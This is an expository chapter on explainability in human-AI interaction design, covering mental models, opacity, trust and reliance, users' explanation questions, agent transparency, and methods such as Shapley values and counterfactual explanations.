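# Explainability, intention and uncertainty in human-AI interaction design: what users need to understand about system behaviour

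## Mental models and the opacity of learned systems

Human-AI interaction design is the part of human-computer interaction that deals with systems that classify, recommend, write or act on a person's behalf. Much of the work concerns what people need to know to use such a system well, which may include why it produced a result, what it is about to do, or how likely it is to be wrong. An explanation is information given in answer to a person's question about why or how the system behaved as it did. A designer can also show the system's uncertainty about whether an output is right, and its intention, which here means the goal or next action behind its behaviour and does not imply consciousness.

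Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data and do not store reasons for it in a form that someone could look up. Anyone who wants to explain that behaviour has to construct the reasons afterwards, so an explanation that is easy to follow may not describe the system accurately.

### Mental models and Norman's gulfs

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, used to predict and interpret it. The term comes from cognitive psychology. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe people building these models through use, starting from what they already know or expect. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, called mental models "neither complete nor accurate" but held that they still guide much of human behaviour. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI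 Systems* (2019), a good mental model also covers the system's limits.

Norman's example was his own refrigerator, which had a freezer compartment, a fresh-food compartment and a control labelled for each. He found that the controls interacted, although the obvious model is that each sets the temperature of its own compartment. He suspected that the machine had only one cooling unit and one thermostat. One control would then set the thermostat and the other would divide the cold air between the compartments, so turning either would change both temperatures. The instruction plate had a table of combined settings and a recommendation to wait 24 hours, but no explanation of the mechanism.

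A refrigerator owner who wants colder milk without changing the freezer temperature faces two difficulties. The first is working out which control to turn and how far. Norman called this gap between what a person wants and the actions a device makes available the gulf of execution. The second, which he called the gulf of evaluation, is working out what state the device is in and whether it matches the goal. In this case the owner can't tell until a day later, when they may no longer remember what they turned.

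Norman blamed users' faulty mental models on the system image, his term for everything the user meets, including knobs, labels, manuals and error messages. Users never see the designer's model of the device, so they have to build their own from the system image. When that image is poor, they make up a model. *The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013) uses the example of the household thermostat. Many people treat it as a valve and turn it to maximum to warm a cold room faster. In most homes it is an on-off switch, so the room warms at the same rate and then overshoots the temperature they wanted.

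With an AI system, the gulf of execution looks narrower at first. Someone who wants a summary of a contract types a request for one. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Systems Treat Intent* that users of recent systems increasingly state an outcome and leave the means to the system. Part of the old difficulty moves to a "gulf of envisioning", described in earlier work by Subramonyam and others that Ram and colleagues cite: users may not know what the task should be, how to instruct the model, or what to expect back. The gulf of evaluation can also widen. The summary arrives in seconds and reads well, but to find out whether it left out an important clause, the user must read the contract, which is the work they hoped to avoid.

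Many people's models of these systems resemble the valve theory of the thermostat. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults, weighting the sample to be nationally representative. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the data and found that 86 per cent correctly identified that chatbots write and answer questions with text. But when asked what happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT, 45 per cent thought that it looks up an exact answer in a database, and another 21 per cent that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Inexperience explains some of this, since 42 per cent of the sample had never used a chatbot. The lookup model leads to bad predictions, because a person who holds it would expect a wrong answer to come from a wrong database entry and would not expect the system to make up a reference.

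Errors of this kind do more harm once a system can act. Programmers often keep a file called .gitignore, which lists files that the version-control program Git should leave out of its records. Sanchez and colleagues describe a user who believes that a coding assistant cannot read the listed files. The assistant can read them, so the user may unknowingly send passwords or other sensitive data to an outside company.

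### Programmed and learned systems

The refrigerator's designer knew how it worked but failed to convey it. Learned systems have a deeper problem, which a simple spam filter can illustrate. A programmer might write a rule that sends any message containing "wire transfer" from an unknown sender to the junk folder. When a message disappears, someone can find the line of code responsible, and the programmer had a reason for writing it.

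A learned filter starts from a large collection of messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam. In the simplest version the filter computes a score for each message:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x stands for one word in the vocabulary and equals 1 if the message contains that word and 0 otherwise. Each w is a weight, a number that determines how much the word counts. If s passes a threshold, the message goes to junk. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights. It compares the filter's output with the human marks, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times.

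Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, arranges many such sums in layers and passes each layer's results through another mathematical function before the next layer uses them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, gives the example of image models, in which early layers may learn to detect edges and simple shapes and later layers combine these into faces or objects. Training produces these features too, without an engineer specifying them.

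The designers of a learned system choose its data, the arrangement of its layers and its measure of error, and they are responsible for those choices, but they do not write the rule that produces a given output. In Norman's terms, they have a model of how the system came to be, but often none that answers the user's question, "why this answer?" A better label or a longer manual cannot convey a model that the designers do not have. Norman also warned in 1986 that a single coherent conceptual model is far easier to provide for a specialised tool such as a spreadsheet than for a general-purpose system, where the task was "perhaps undoable". Chatbots are among the most general-purpose software systems, so this warning applies to them.

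### Language models, reasoning traces and agents

A language model is a learned system that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A separate procedure picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process. The choice can involve chance, so the same request may produce different answers. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses two further points that users tend to miss. The model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so correcting a chatbot does not change them. The product can also include other components besides the model, such as hidden instructions, filters, search tools and a separate store of notes about the user. A chatbot that seems to remember last week's conversation is probably drawing on these notes.

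Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that sits dry until it is "drowned" and lives up high until it is "ground". A model without a trace answered "sugar cube" and gave a fluent justification. A reasoning model compared a pencil, a candle and coffee beans with the clues and answered "coffee bean". Developers train models to write traces because the extra steps improve the answers. A trace also looks like an explanation, but showing that it is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the answer, requires separate evidence.

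An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as browsing, editing files or making purchases. Software around the model treats some of its outputs as commands, runs them, and feeds the results back as input. Each step is still next-token prediction, as Lin points out, but the loop can work through a long task. Besides judging a finished answer, users may need to anticipate the agent's actions.

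### Three kinds of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot see or cannot follow its workings, so opacity depends on the person as well as the system. People use the word for quite different obstacles, and the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three of them in *How the Machine "Thinks"*.

One source of opacity is secrecy, where a company or state hides how its system works to protect a competitive advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity, but much remains undisclosed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, and least about those that companies use only internally.

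Another obstacle to understanding these systems is a lack of technical literacy. Reading code and statistics is a specialist skill, so most people learn nothing from a published program. Teaching helps only to a degree, since few users of a bank's website will take a course in machine learning to understand the bank's loan decisions.

The remaining obstacle is a mismatch between computation in many dimensions and the way people reason. One of Burrell's examples was a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how they recognise an 8 might mention its two closed loops. The network does not divide the task into such parts. All its weights can be inspected, but they do not correspond to loops, bars or strokes.

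Neither disclosure nor teaching removes this mismatch. Some developers publish their models' weights, and a trained engineer can check every multiplication, but a complete record of the arithmetic doesn't give a reason that a person could use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Computer Weekly, how and why models behave in certain ways is often hard to predict "even for developers". Researchers have methods that translate part of the computation into human terms, but these translations can be wrong or incomplete, so the question of faithfulness remains.

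The distinction matters for policy and design because people often propose a remedy for one obstacle to solve another. A law that forces a company to publish its model addresses secrecy but does little for the rejected loan applicant.

### Trust and reliance

People routinely use systems they do not understand, and trust is a large part of how they manage it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that another person or a machine will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output.

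Lee and See place trust and reliance in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitude to intention to action, and the chain can break at several points. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, an employee may follow a scheduling system they distrust because their employer requires it. Trust and reliance therefore require separate measures, such as a questionnaire for trust and a log of accepted recommendations for reliance.

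Users can trust an automated system too much or too little. Lee and See describe an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control as it flew the aircraft into a crash. They also describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned. Paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake when they rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

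Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong; accepting wrong outputs is overreliance. The right overall level of trust is not enough to ensure appropriate reliance. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100. A user who knows this figure but cannot tell good outputs from bad might accept 80 per cent of them at random. On average, that user would accept 64 correct outputs and reject 4 wrong ones, and so act appropriately in 68 cases. Accepting every output would be appropriate in 80 cases. To do better than that, the user needs some way of telling which outputs are wrong.

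Lee and See list three kinds of information that trust can be based on: performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). The mismatch that Burrell described mainly deprives users of information about process. Users of a learned system must then rely on its past performance and its maker's stated aims, and Lee and See note that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile.

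### Testing what a user understands

People's own reports of how well they understand a system can be misleading. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a six-item questionnaire on how predictable a system feels, with statements such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." They then had 200 people predict the outputs of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts, varying whether it came with explanations and how much randomness it contained. Explanations changed how predictable the system felt but not how well people predicted its outputs. Added randomness made people's predictions worse without making the system feel less predictable.

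People who rated the system as more predictable tended to predict it better, but people who trusted it more tended to predict it worse. This was one experiment with a fairly simple classifier, and it does not rule out that explanations sometimes improve prediction. Still, it shows that a designer who only asks users whether they feel informed could adopt a feature that changes that feeling and nothing else. Schuff and colleagues compare this to a classroom study in which students in active lessons learned more than students in passive lectures but felt they had learned less.

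A more basic reason to prefer a behavioural test is that people use mental models to predict and act, so a model's faults show up in their predictions and actions. The person who treats the thermostat as a valve could explain it confidently and coherently in an interview, but asking whether the room will reach 20 degrees sooner with the dial at 30 would reveal the error. Sanchez and colleagues complain that results are hard to compare because researchers study mental models with different methods (interviews, drawings, think-aloud sessions and prediction tests), each with its own assumptions.

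Testing whether users can predict a system's behaviour does not measure everything they need to understand either. Someone might predict exactly which loan applications a model will reject and still be unable to tell which rejections are mistakes. Testing that ability requires asking users to decide whether to accept a particular output or allow a particular action.

### Why, what next, how sure

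*How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021) argues that intelligent systems violate basic rules of interface design, such as predictable output and easy error correction. This leaves users with questions that a well-designed ordinary appliance would not raise. Researchers have sorted these questions into much finer categories, but three recur.

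"Why?" is a question about what produced a result. "What next?" is about an action the user may still be able to stop. "How sure?" is about how well the output matches the world, and a single case seldom settles it, because a system that gives a 90 per cent chance of being right will still be wrong one time in ten. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, an explanation may truthfully report that a loan model rejected an applicant because of low income, even though the income figure was a typing error.

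Suppose an agent arranging a business trip tells the traveller that it is about to buy a non-refundable ticket for the 07:40 train. She knows what the agent will do next, but not why it chose the 07:40 over the 09:10. The reason may have been the price or a guess about when her meeting starts. She also does not know how likely it is that the agent read the timetable correctly. She can still cancel the purchase, but she has little information to help her decide whether she should.

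## The questions users ask about a system

Around 2000, researchers were already studying what people need to know about software that acts for them. Several laboratories were building context-aware systems, which sense facts such as who is in a room, infer what those people want, and act on the inference. Such a system might redirect a person's phone calls to the office they had just entered.

In 2001, Bellotti and Edwards argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* that context-aware systems would often act wrongly, because the right action depends on things that sensors can't detect. For example, a person dictating a document might welcome a call, but perhaps not if the document is a resignation letter. Only that person can decide whether to take the call, and to decide, they need to know what the system is about to do. Bellotti and Edwards therefore wanted these systems to be intelligible,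 meaning that they could show users "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it".

The household thermostat misleads many people about how fast a room will warm, but it usually displays its target temperature, so an owner who finds the room far hotter than that can infer that the air conditioner has a fault. PEPYS, an office system that recorded people's activities and often misread them, gave no feedback. One researcher learned only later that it had tracked her movements before she volunteered to use it.

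### Collecting the questions

Bellotti and Edwards reasoned from examples without surveying anyone. Lim and Dey crowdsourced questions from potential users about scenarios involving context-aware applications and sorted the questions into types, according to *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020).

A spam filter that has moved a message to the junk folder can illustrate the five best-known types. A user might ask what the filter did with the message ("what"), why it put the message in the junk folder ("why") and why it did not leave it in the inbox ("why not"). The user might also ask what the filter would do with the same message from a known sender ("what if") and how to get the next such message through ("how to"). Lim and Dey's early scheme also had types for certainty ("how sure?") and control. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An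 and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, describes a classification of explanations that still uses nearly the same types.

Liao, Gruen and Miller built the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank by listing the kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce and working back to the questions each kind could answer. This added two types of question to those they took from Lim and Dey. "How to be that" covers what would have to change for the system to give a different result, and "how to still be this" covers how much could change without altering the result. They also included further questions about training data, output and performance, which brought the bank to nine categories.

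They then took the list to 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, who worked on products such as medical and supply-chain software. The interviews produced 170 user questions. The nine categories covered 124 of these, and another 22 applied to only one product. The remaining 24 led to new entries, for instance on how the system changes over time.

The designers often ranked "why" questions at the top and said they came up mostly when a result surprised someone. Surprised users tend to want to know why they did not get the result they expected, and the available techniques were poor at explaining this. One designer working on clothing sales forecasts complained that a popular explanation method would attribute a garment's poor forecast to its boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would do any better. The designers ranked performance figures near the bottom. Several dismissed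 confidence scores because users could not tell from them whether to trust the result.

These questions are second-hand, since the designers reported what their users asked. This problem is common in this literature. Eiband and colleagues noted in their review of 222 papers that "user questions" do not always come from users. A list based on the explanations algorithms can produce is also likely to miss questions that algorithms cannot be used to answer.

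Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, found such gaps when they watched 12 art historians use an image-search system for their own research. The historians thought aloud for about 25 minutes each, without being prompted to ask for explanations. Their remarks led to 11 questions that the bank lacked. Some were basic, such as what a button does or which museum a painting comes from. The historians also wanted to know who had made the system and whether it was learning from their searches. Sipos and colleagues see a similar pattern in a study by Kim and others of 20 users of a bird-identification app. All 20 wanted practically useful information, but mostly the technical professionals wanted details of the system.

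### A refused loan

What people want explained about a system depends largely on their role. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, a clerk passes the refusal on to the applicant, and an auditor inspects the bank's lending a year later. The clerk, the applicant and the auditor could all ask for an explanation, but they would want to know different things.

| Subject | Applicant | Bank clerk | Auditor |
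|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Which facts about me did the bank use, and are they right? | Is anything in this file missing or out of date? | Whose past loans did the model learn from, and which groups are missing? |
| Reasons | Why did the bank refuse me? | Why a refusal, when the file looks sound to me? | Which factors carry the most weight across all decisions? |
| Change | What would I have to change to get the loan? | What would the model recommend with a corrected income? | Has the model changed since the last inspection? |
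| Error | Could this be a mistake? | Is this the kind of case that the model gets wrong? | How often does the bank turn away people who would have repaid, and does that rate differ between groups? |
| Responsibility | Who can reverse the decision? | May I override it? | Who approved the model, and for what purpose? |

An answer that serves one of them may be useless to another. The auditor can use the finding that income carries the most weight across 50,000 decisions, but the applicant still does not know what decided her case. Nor can the auditor tell from the reason for her refusal, however accurate, whether the bank turns down applicants from one neighbourhood more often than those from another. The IBM designers similarly associated questions about a model's overall logic with people in quality-control roles, and "why" questions with surprises in everyday use.

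The applicant is the hardest of the three to provide for, because she may never see the system's interface. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied 24 lay people in something like her position, recruited from a job agency and from an apartment complex that housed mainly retirees. Each participant decided whether an institution should adopt one of two systems, an algorithm that predicts employment prospects or a health wristband for elderly care. They could question a researcher about the system in two 15-minute rounds, and they saw the XAI Question Bank only in the second.

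Participants who thought the system risky asked about the institution's intentions in deploying it. Those who saw little risk asked more about how it worked. The answers made participants more confident in their decisions, but participants had trouble judging how well they understood the system. They were voting on whether to adopt it, so their questions may well have been less pointed than those of someone appealing a decision about themselves, such as a refused loan.

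### Goal, reasoning and outcome

The question bank fits systems that hand over a result for a person to use. A soldier working next to a robot that moves by itself also has to keep track of what it is doing. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, wrote for such operators at the US Army Research Laboratory. They started from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, a person's grasp of a changing environment. According to the theory, people perceive what is there, understand what it means, and project what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned these into three levels of information about an automated teammate:

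1. its current state and goal, and the action it proposes
2. its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account
3. the outcome it predicts, the likelihood of success, and any uncertainty in those predictions

The first level covers intention, the second explanation, and the third uncertainty, so an operator can find answers to "what next?", "why?" and "how sure?" on one display. Chen and colleagues do not expect every operator to work through every level in order. An operator with only seconds to act may need the proposed action and its likely outcome but not the reasoning.

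The levels come from theory rather than from operators' questions, but they have some experimental support. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Selkowitz and others, 2018), participants watched a virtual environment for threats while monitoring a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each used four versions of the robot's display. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display showed all three levels than when it showed only the first two. Adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further gain.

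That display showed the uncertainty as halos around symbols for things the robot had detected nearby. Those detections belong to the model's first level, although uncertainty is part of its third. A teammate can be unsure about what is in front of it, which constraint matters most, or how things will turn out. It therefore seems better to treat uncertainty as something a designer can attach to any level.

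### An agent books museum tickets

Suppose a mother asks an agent to book four museum tickets for Saturday morning. The agent reports that it found no morning slots on the museum's own site. It proposes to pay a reseller for entry at 12:30, with no refunds. Before she approves the purchase, and perhaps again afterwards, she might ask:

- What exactly will it buy, for which day, and from whom?
- Why this time and this seller, and what did it count as "best"?
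- Were there really no morning tickets, or did a page fail to load?
- Where did it read that the reseller's tickets are valid?
- What did it assume about the children's ages, and how sure is it?
- What happens if I approve, and can I undo it?
- What did it do in the end, and which of my details did it pass on?

Several of these questions have come up in research on agents and similar software. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) examines the criteria that agents apply when the user has set none, and cites a participant in an older study who complained that a navigation app presented its route as the best without indicating in what respect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who oversaw an agent wanted more help seeing when and why it had failed to find something, and they paid attention to its sources. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026),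 an interview and survey study, software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

Bellotti and Edwards had a rule for when such a system should consult the user. If the system has only slight doubt about what the user wants, it can act and let the user correct the result. If the doubt is significant, it should ask for confirmation first, and if it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice. By this rule the agent should at least ask, since 12:30 is not the morning. But doubt can't be the only consideration, because the first option assumes that the user can correct a mistake. The mother can't do that with a non-refundable ticket, even if the agent had little doubt about what she wanted.

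Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, propose that agents should give users three kinds of explanation. An action-process explanation describes how the agent interpreted the goal, which steps it took, in what order and why. The mother would benefit most from seeing the planned steps before the agent carries them out, so she can correct any misreading. An uncertainty explanation covers what information the agent lacks, what it has assumed, and where its result is most likely to be unreliable. This matters more in a long task, because an unchecked assumption about a child's age in step two can affect the payment in step nine.

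Coordination explanations apply when an agent divides its task among smaller agents, called sub-agents. One might find the reseller's offer and another might check it. If the second only reads the first one's notes, their agreement adds no evidence, but Jang and Sundar expect people to take it as confirmation. A coordination explanation would therefore state whether the sub-agents worked independently and how the system resolved any disagreement.

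A user who thinks the agent is a single program has no reason to ask about any of this, so a researcher who only collected users' questions would probably miss it. This is a reason to add questions drawn from theory. Relying on theory is also a weakness here, because Jang and Sundar's position paper does not test whether the three accounts help. They call for user studies and warn that giving all three accounts at once could overwhelm people and weaken their oversight.

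### Uncertain output or opacity

Most of these lists assume that users need to see into the system to some degree. In the 2021 workshop paper *How to Manage Output Uncertainty*, Zhang and Hußmann argue that opacity is not the core problem for end users. Few drivers understand how a car's brakes work, but this doesn't bother them because the car reliably slows when they press the pedal. By contrast, someone whose email program sorts messages by a few simple rules can read every rule but still has to check the folders, because the rules only roughly match how that person would sort the messages.

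Zhang and Hußmann conclude that the actual problem is output uncertainty, meaning that users can't be sure whether a particular output is correct. Opacity matters because it adds to this uncertainty. They prefer tools that people steer to systems that present a finished answer for approval. One of their examples is an image-search tool that lets physicians refine the results by cropping an image or pinning good examples.

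Some of what the IBM designers reported fits this view. If people mostly ask "why?" after a surprise, many of them may really be asking whether the system has made a mistake. The designers also complained that confidence scores left users still wondering whether they could trust the result.

But people also need reasons for outputs that they accept as correct. One of the designers worked on software that predicts late deliveries, and said of its users that "the reason is going to determine what their next action is". They can do nothing about a storm, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. Even with a more certain prediction, they would not know which kind of problem was causing the delay. These users work directly with the system, so they belong to the group that Zhang and Hußmann had in mind.

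Zhang and Hußmann's claim doesn't cover the refused applicant, because they limit it to people who work with a system and allow that others, such as regulators, may have different needs. But her case shows what that limit leaves out. Suppose the model applied the bank's criteria correctly, and one of them counts her postcode against her. She may think that criterion is unfair, but she can't contest it unless she knows the bank used it. Schmude and colleagues list contesting decisions among the things explanations help people do.

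Zhang and Hußmann's argument is strongest where everyone agrees on what a correct output would be, as with the brakes. There is no such agreement for the museum tickets, because whether the 12:30 tickets from a reseller are the best option depends on whether the agent ranked the offers by price, time or something else. The mother can't judge its choice until she knows which.

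## What makes something an explanation

A loan applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down. The bank could publish its model, switch to a simpler one, tell her which facts led to the refusal, or argue that refusing her was sensible. Only telling her which facts led to the refusal answers her question, although people call all four "explaining the decision".

### Transparency, interpretability, explanation and justification

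Transparency means that outsiders can access information about a system, such as its code, its training data or the procedure behind it. Kim and Doshi-Velez, in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, list it separately from interpretable models and from inspecting a model's outputs afterwards. A bank that publishes all ten million weights of its model is transparent, but applicants can't understand them, and the bank hasn't answered a question or defended a decision.

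*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) adopts an earlier definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Suppose another bank decides applications by three short rules that it keeps secret. Its model is interpretable, because anyone who saw the rules could work out why an application failed. But the model is not transparent, and the bank has given no explanation or justification.

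"The model turned you down because your debts are high for your income" is an explanation. It answers a question about one decision, even if the model is secret and far too complicated to follow, and it doesn't imply that the decision was right.

A justification gives reasons for thinking a decision is good, whether or not those reasons influenced it. A bank that refuses a woman a loan might say that people with debts like hers often fail to repay. That could be a sound reason to refuse her even if the bank's model actually used her postcode.

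An explanation can also be correct without justifying a decision. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. "Low risk because she has asthma" would correctly explain the model's output for a patient, but it would not justify delaying her treatment.

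Researchers do not keep to these meanings. The articles that Zhang and colleagues reviewed in 2025 still often used terms such as interpretability, transparency and explainability interchangeably, and Miller himself treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing.

### Lipton's critique of "interpretability"

Lipton noticed that many papers called a model interpretable without defining the word. He concluded that the term was ill-defined and covered several distinct ideas, rather than having an agreed definition that nobody had written down.

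Some authors meant that people could understand how the model works. Lipton called this transparency, a narrower use of the word than the one above, and found three versions of it:

- simulatability: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time
- decomposability: every input, weight and step has a meaning that someone could put into words
- algorithmic transparency: the training procedure has known properties, such as always arriving at the same solution

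Other authors meant post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works.

A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. Mathematicians understand well how to train a weighted sum like the simple spam filter, but nobody could work through one with a 100,000-word vocabulary by hand. Even a single weight can be hard to interpret. In Lipton's example, the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk might be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age. He therefore rejected the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks, and asked authors to state which property they meant.

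Lipton pointed out that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency either. Nobody can trace each step of a colleague's thinking, and people's stated reasons may come from a different process than their decisions. Admissions officers, for example, have attributed discriminatory decisions to "leadership" or "originality". They presented a justification as an explanation, and Lipton warned that developers could build systems that do the same, deliberately or not.

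A model could meet a precise definition of transparency and still leave the applicant without an answer, because all three kinds of transparency concern the model and its training, and her question is about one refusal.

### What people expect from an explanation

Miller suspected that AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about good explanations, so he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His conclusions remain a common starting point, for example in *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026).

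People ask contrastive questions, as the surprised users of the IBM products did. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Miller considered this perhaps the most important finding. He calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. Knowing the foil also allows a shorter answer. A program explaining why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle can cite the eight legs and leave out the eyes and wings.

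People seldom state the foil, so a program often has to guess it. The applicant may be comparing her refusal with an approval, with a smaller loan, or with a neighbour on the same salary who got the money. If the program guesses wrong, it gives a true answer to a question she didn't ask. Miller suggests asking for the foil where possible and otherwise assuming that it is the normal case. He also reports a dissenting view that some "why" questions have no foil and come from curiosity about the whole chain of causes. An auditor who wants to know how the model reaches its decisions is probably asking this kind of question. Contrastive explanation therefore seems a good default for users surprised by a decision, but not for auditors.

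Miller's review also found that people explain an event by selecting one or two of its causes, since a full list would be very long even for a simple event. They favour unusual causes. Faulty seals seem a better explanation of the space shuttle Challenger's explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. The choice also depends on whose perspective people take. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car, and then completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who imagined themselves as Mr Jones's relatives tended to pick out his unusual route home, if the story mentioned one. Those who imagined themselves as the teenager's family more often imagined the teenager acting differently.

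A program that copies people's habit of citing unusual causes could hide the cause that matters most. People leave oxygen out of explanations of the Challenger disaster because it is present at every launch. If a bank's model marks down everyone from one postcode, that penalty is just as constant for the people who live there. The program might mention an applicant's missed payment and omit the postcode penalty, which she would have much better grounds to contest.

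People also find probabilities unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause comes with them. This is a problem when explaining learned systems, which may provide only probabilities. In a dialogue Miller invented, a person asks a program how it knows that spiders have eight legs. It can only reply that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider".

Explanation is a kind of conversation, and speakers adjust it to what they think the listener already knows. In one experiment, participants explaining why a boy had assaulted someone at school chose different causes depending on whether their listener already knew about the boy or about the circumstances of the fight. Leaving out irrelevant material also matters. In another experiment, people predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, and their predictions were less extreme when they also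 read irrelevant facts about him.

Fitting an explanation to its listener can turn into persuasion. Miller writes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better "if we want them to act in some positive way", but a bank and an applicant may disagree about what counts as positive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on the same body of research but argues that interactive explanations should make decisions easier to contest. That limits how far explanations can be tailored. The system can change the wording and level of detail for each person, but two applicants with the same refusal should be able to compare their explanations and see that the bank treated them alike.

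### Feature attribution

Feature attribution answers a version of "why?" by giving each input a number for how much it contributed to the output, compared with a baseline.

LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of a case with some of the inputs switched off. It runs the copies through the model and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the outputs, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The weights in that sum are the attributions.

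In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of this additive form. They then set three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing input must get zero, and an input's contribution must not shrink if the model changes so that the input has more effect. Only Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a payout among players who earned it together, meet all three. Lundberg and Lee called their method SHAP.

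The loan case with two inputs shows how it works. Suppose the model gives each application an approval probability, which averages 0.5 over all applicants. If we know only this applicant's income, the average for people with that income is 0.4. If we know only her debt, it is 0.3. With both known, the model gives her 0.1. The drop from 0.5 to 0.1 is the amount to divide, but how much of it belongs to each input depends on which one we learn first:

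| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The two values sum to −0.4, which is exactly the drop. For any number of inputs n, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

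The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes input i. The term v(S) is the average output when only the inputs in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. Because 20 inputs form over a million sets, in practice programs estimate the values from a sample.

Shapley values have a foil, but the user doesn't choose it. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values explain why the model gave this output rather than the average output. But the applicant was hoping for an approval, and perhaps no real customer scores exactly the average of 0.5.

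The values also depend on what counts as a separate input. Suppose the bank's file lists the same debt twice, once in pounds and once in euros. Applying Kumar and colleagues' formulas for such duplicates to the numbers above gives about −0.17 for income and −0.12 for each debt entry. Income now ranks first, although the model's decisions have not changed.

There is also more than one way to calculate the average for a partly known applicant. Averaging over real people with her income can credit an input the model never uses, if that input is correlated with one the model uses. Combining her income with debts drawn from all customers avoids this, but it can create applicants unlike any in the training data, and the model's outputs for them may mean little. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact values can give weight to irrelevant inputs and none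 to relevant ones, which raises the separate issue of faithfulness.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. It answers the applicant's question "What would have to be different for me to get the loan?" Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for people who are subject to automated decisions, because they can use it without understanding the model. A program finds a counterfactual by keeping the model fixed and searching for altered data x′ that solve:

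min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output she wants. The first term is large if the output for the altered application is far from the target, and the second is large if the altered application differs a lot from the real one. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target.

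For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely people differ on input k. Dividing by it makes a change in income comparable with a change in debt or age. Adding up absolute differences tends to leave most inputs unchanged, so the explanation is short.

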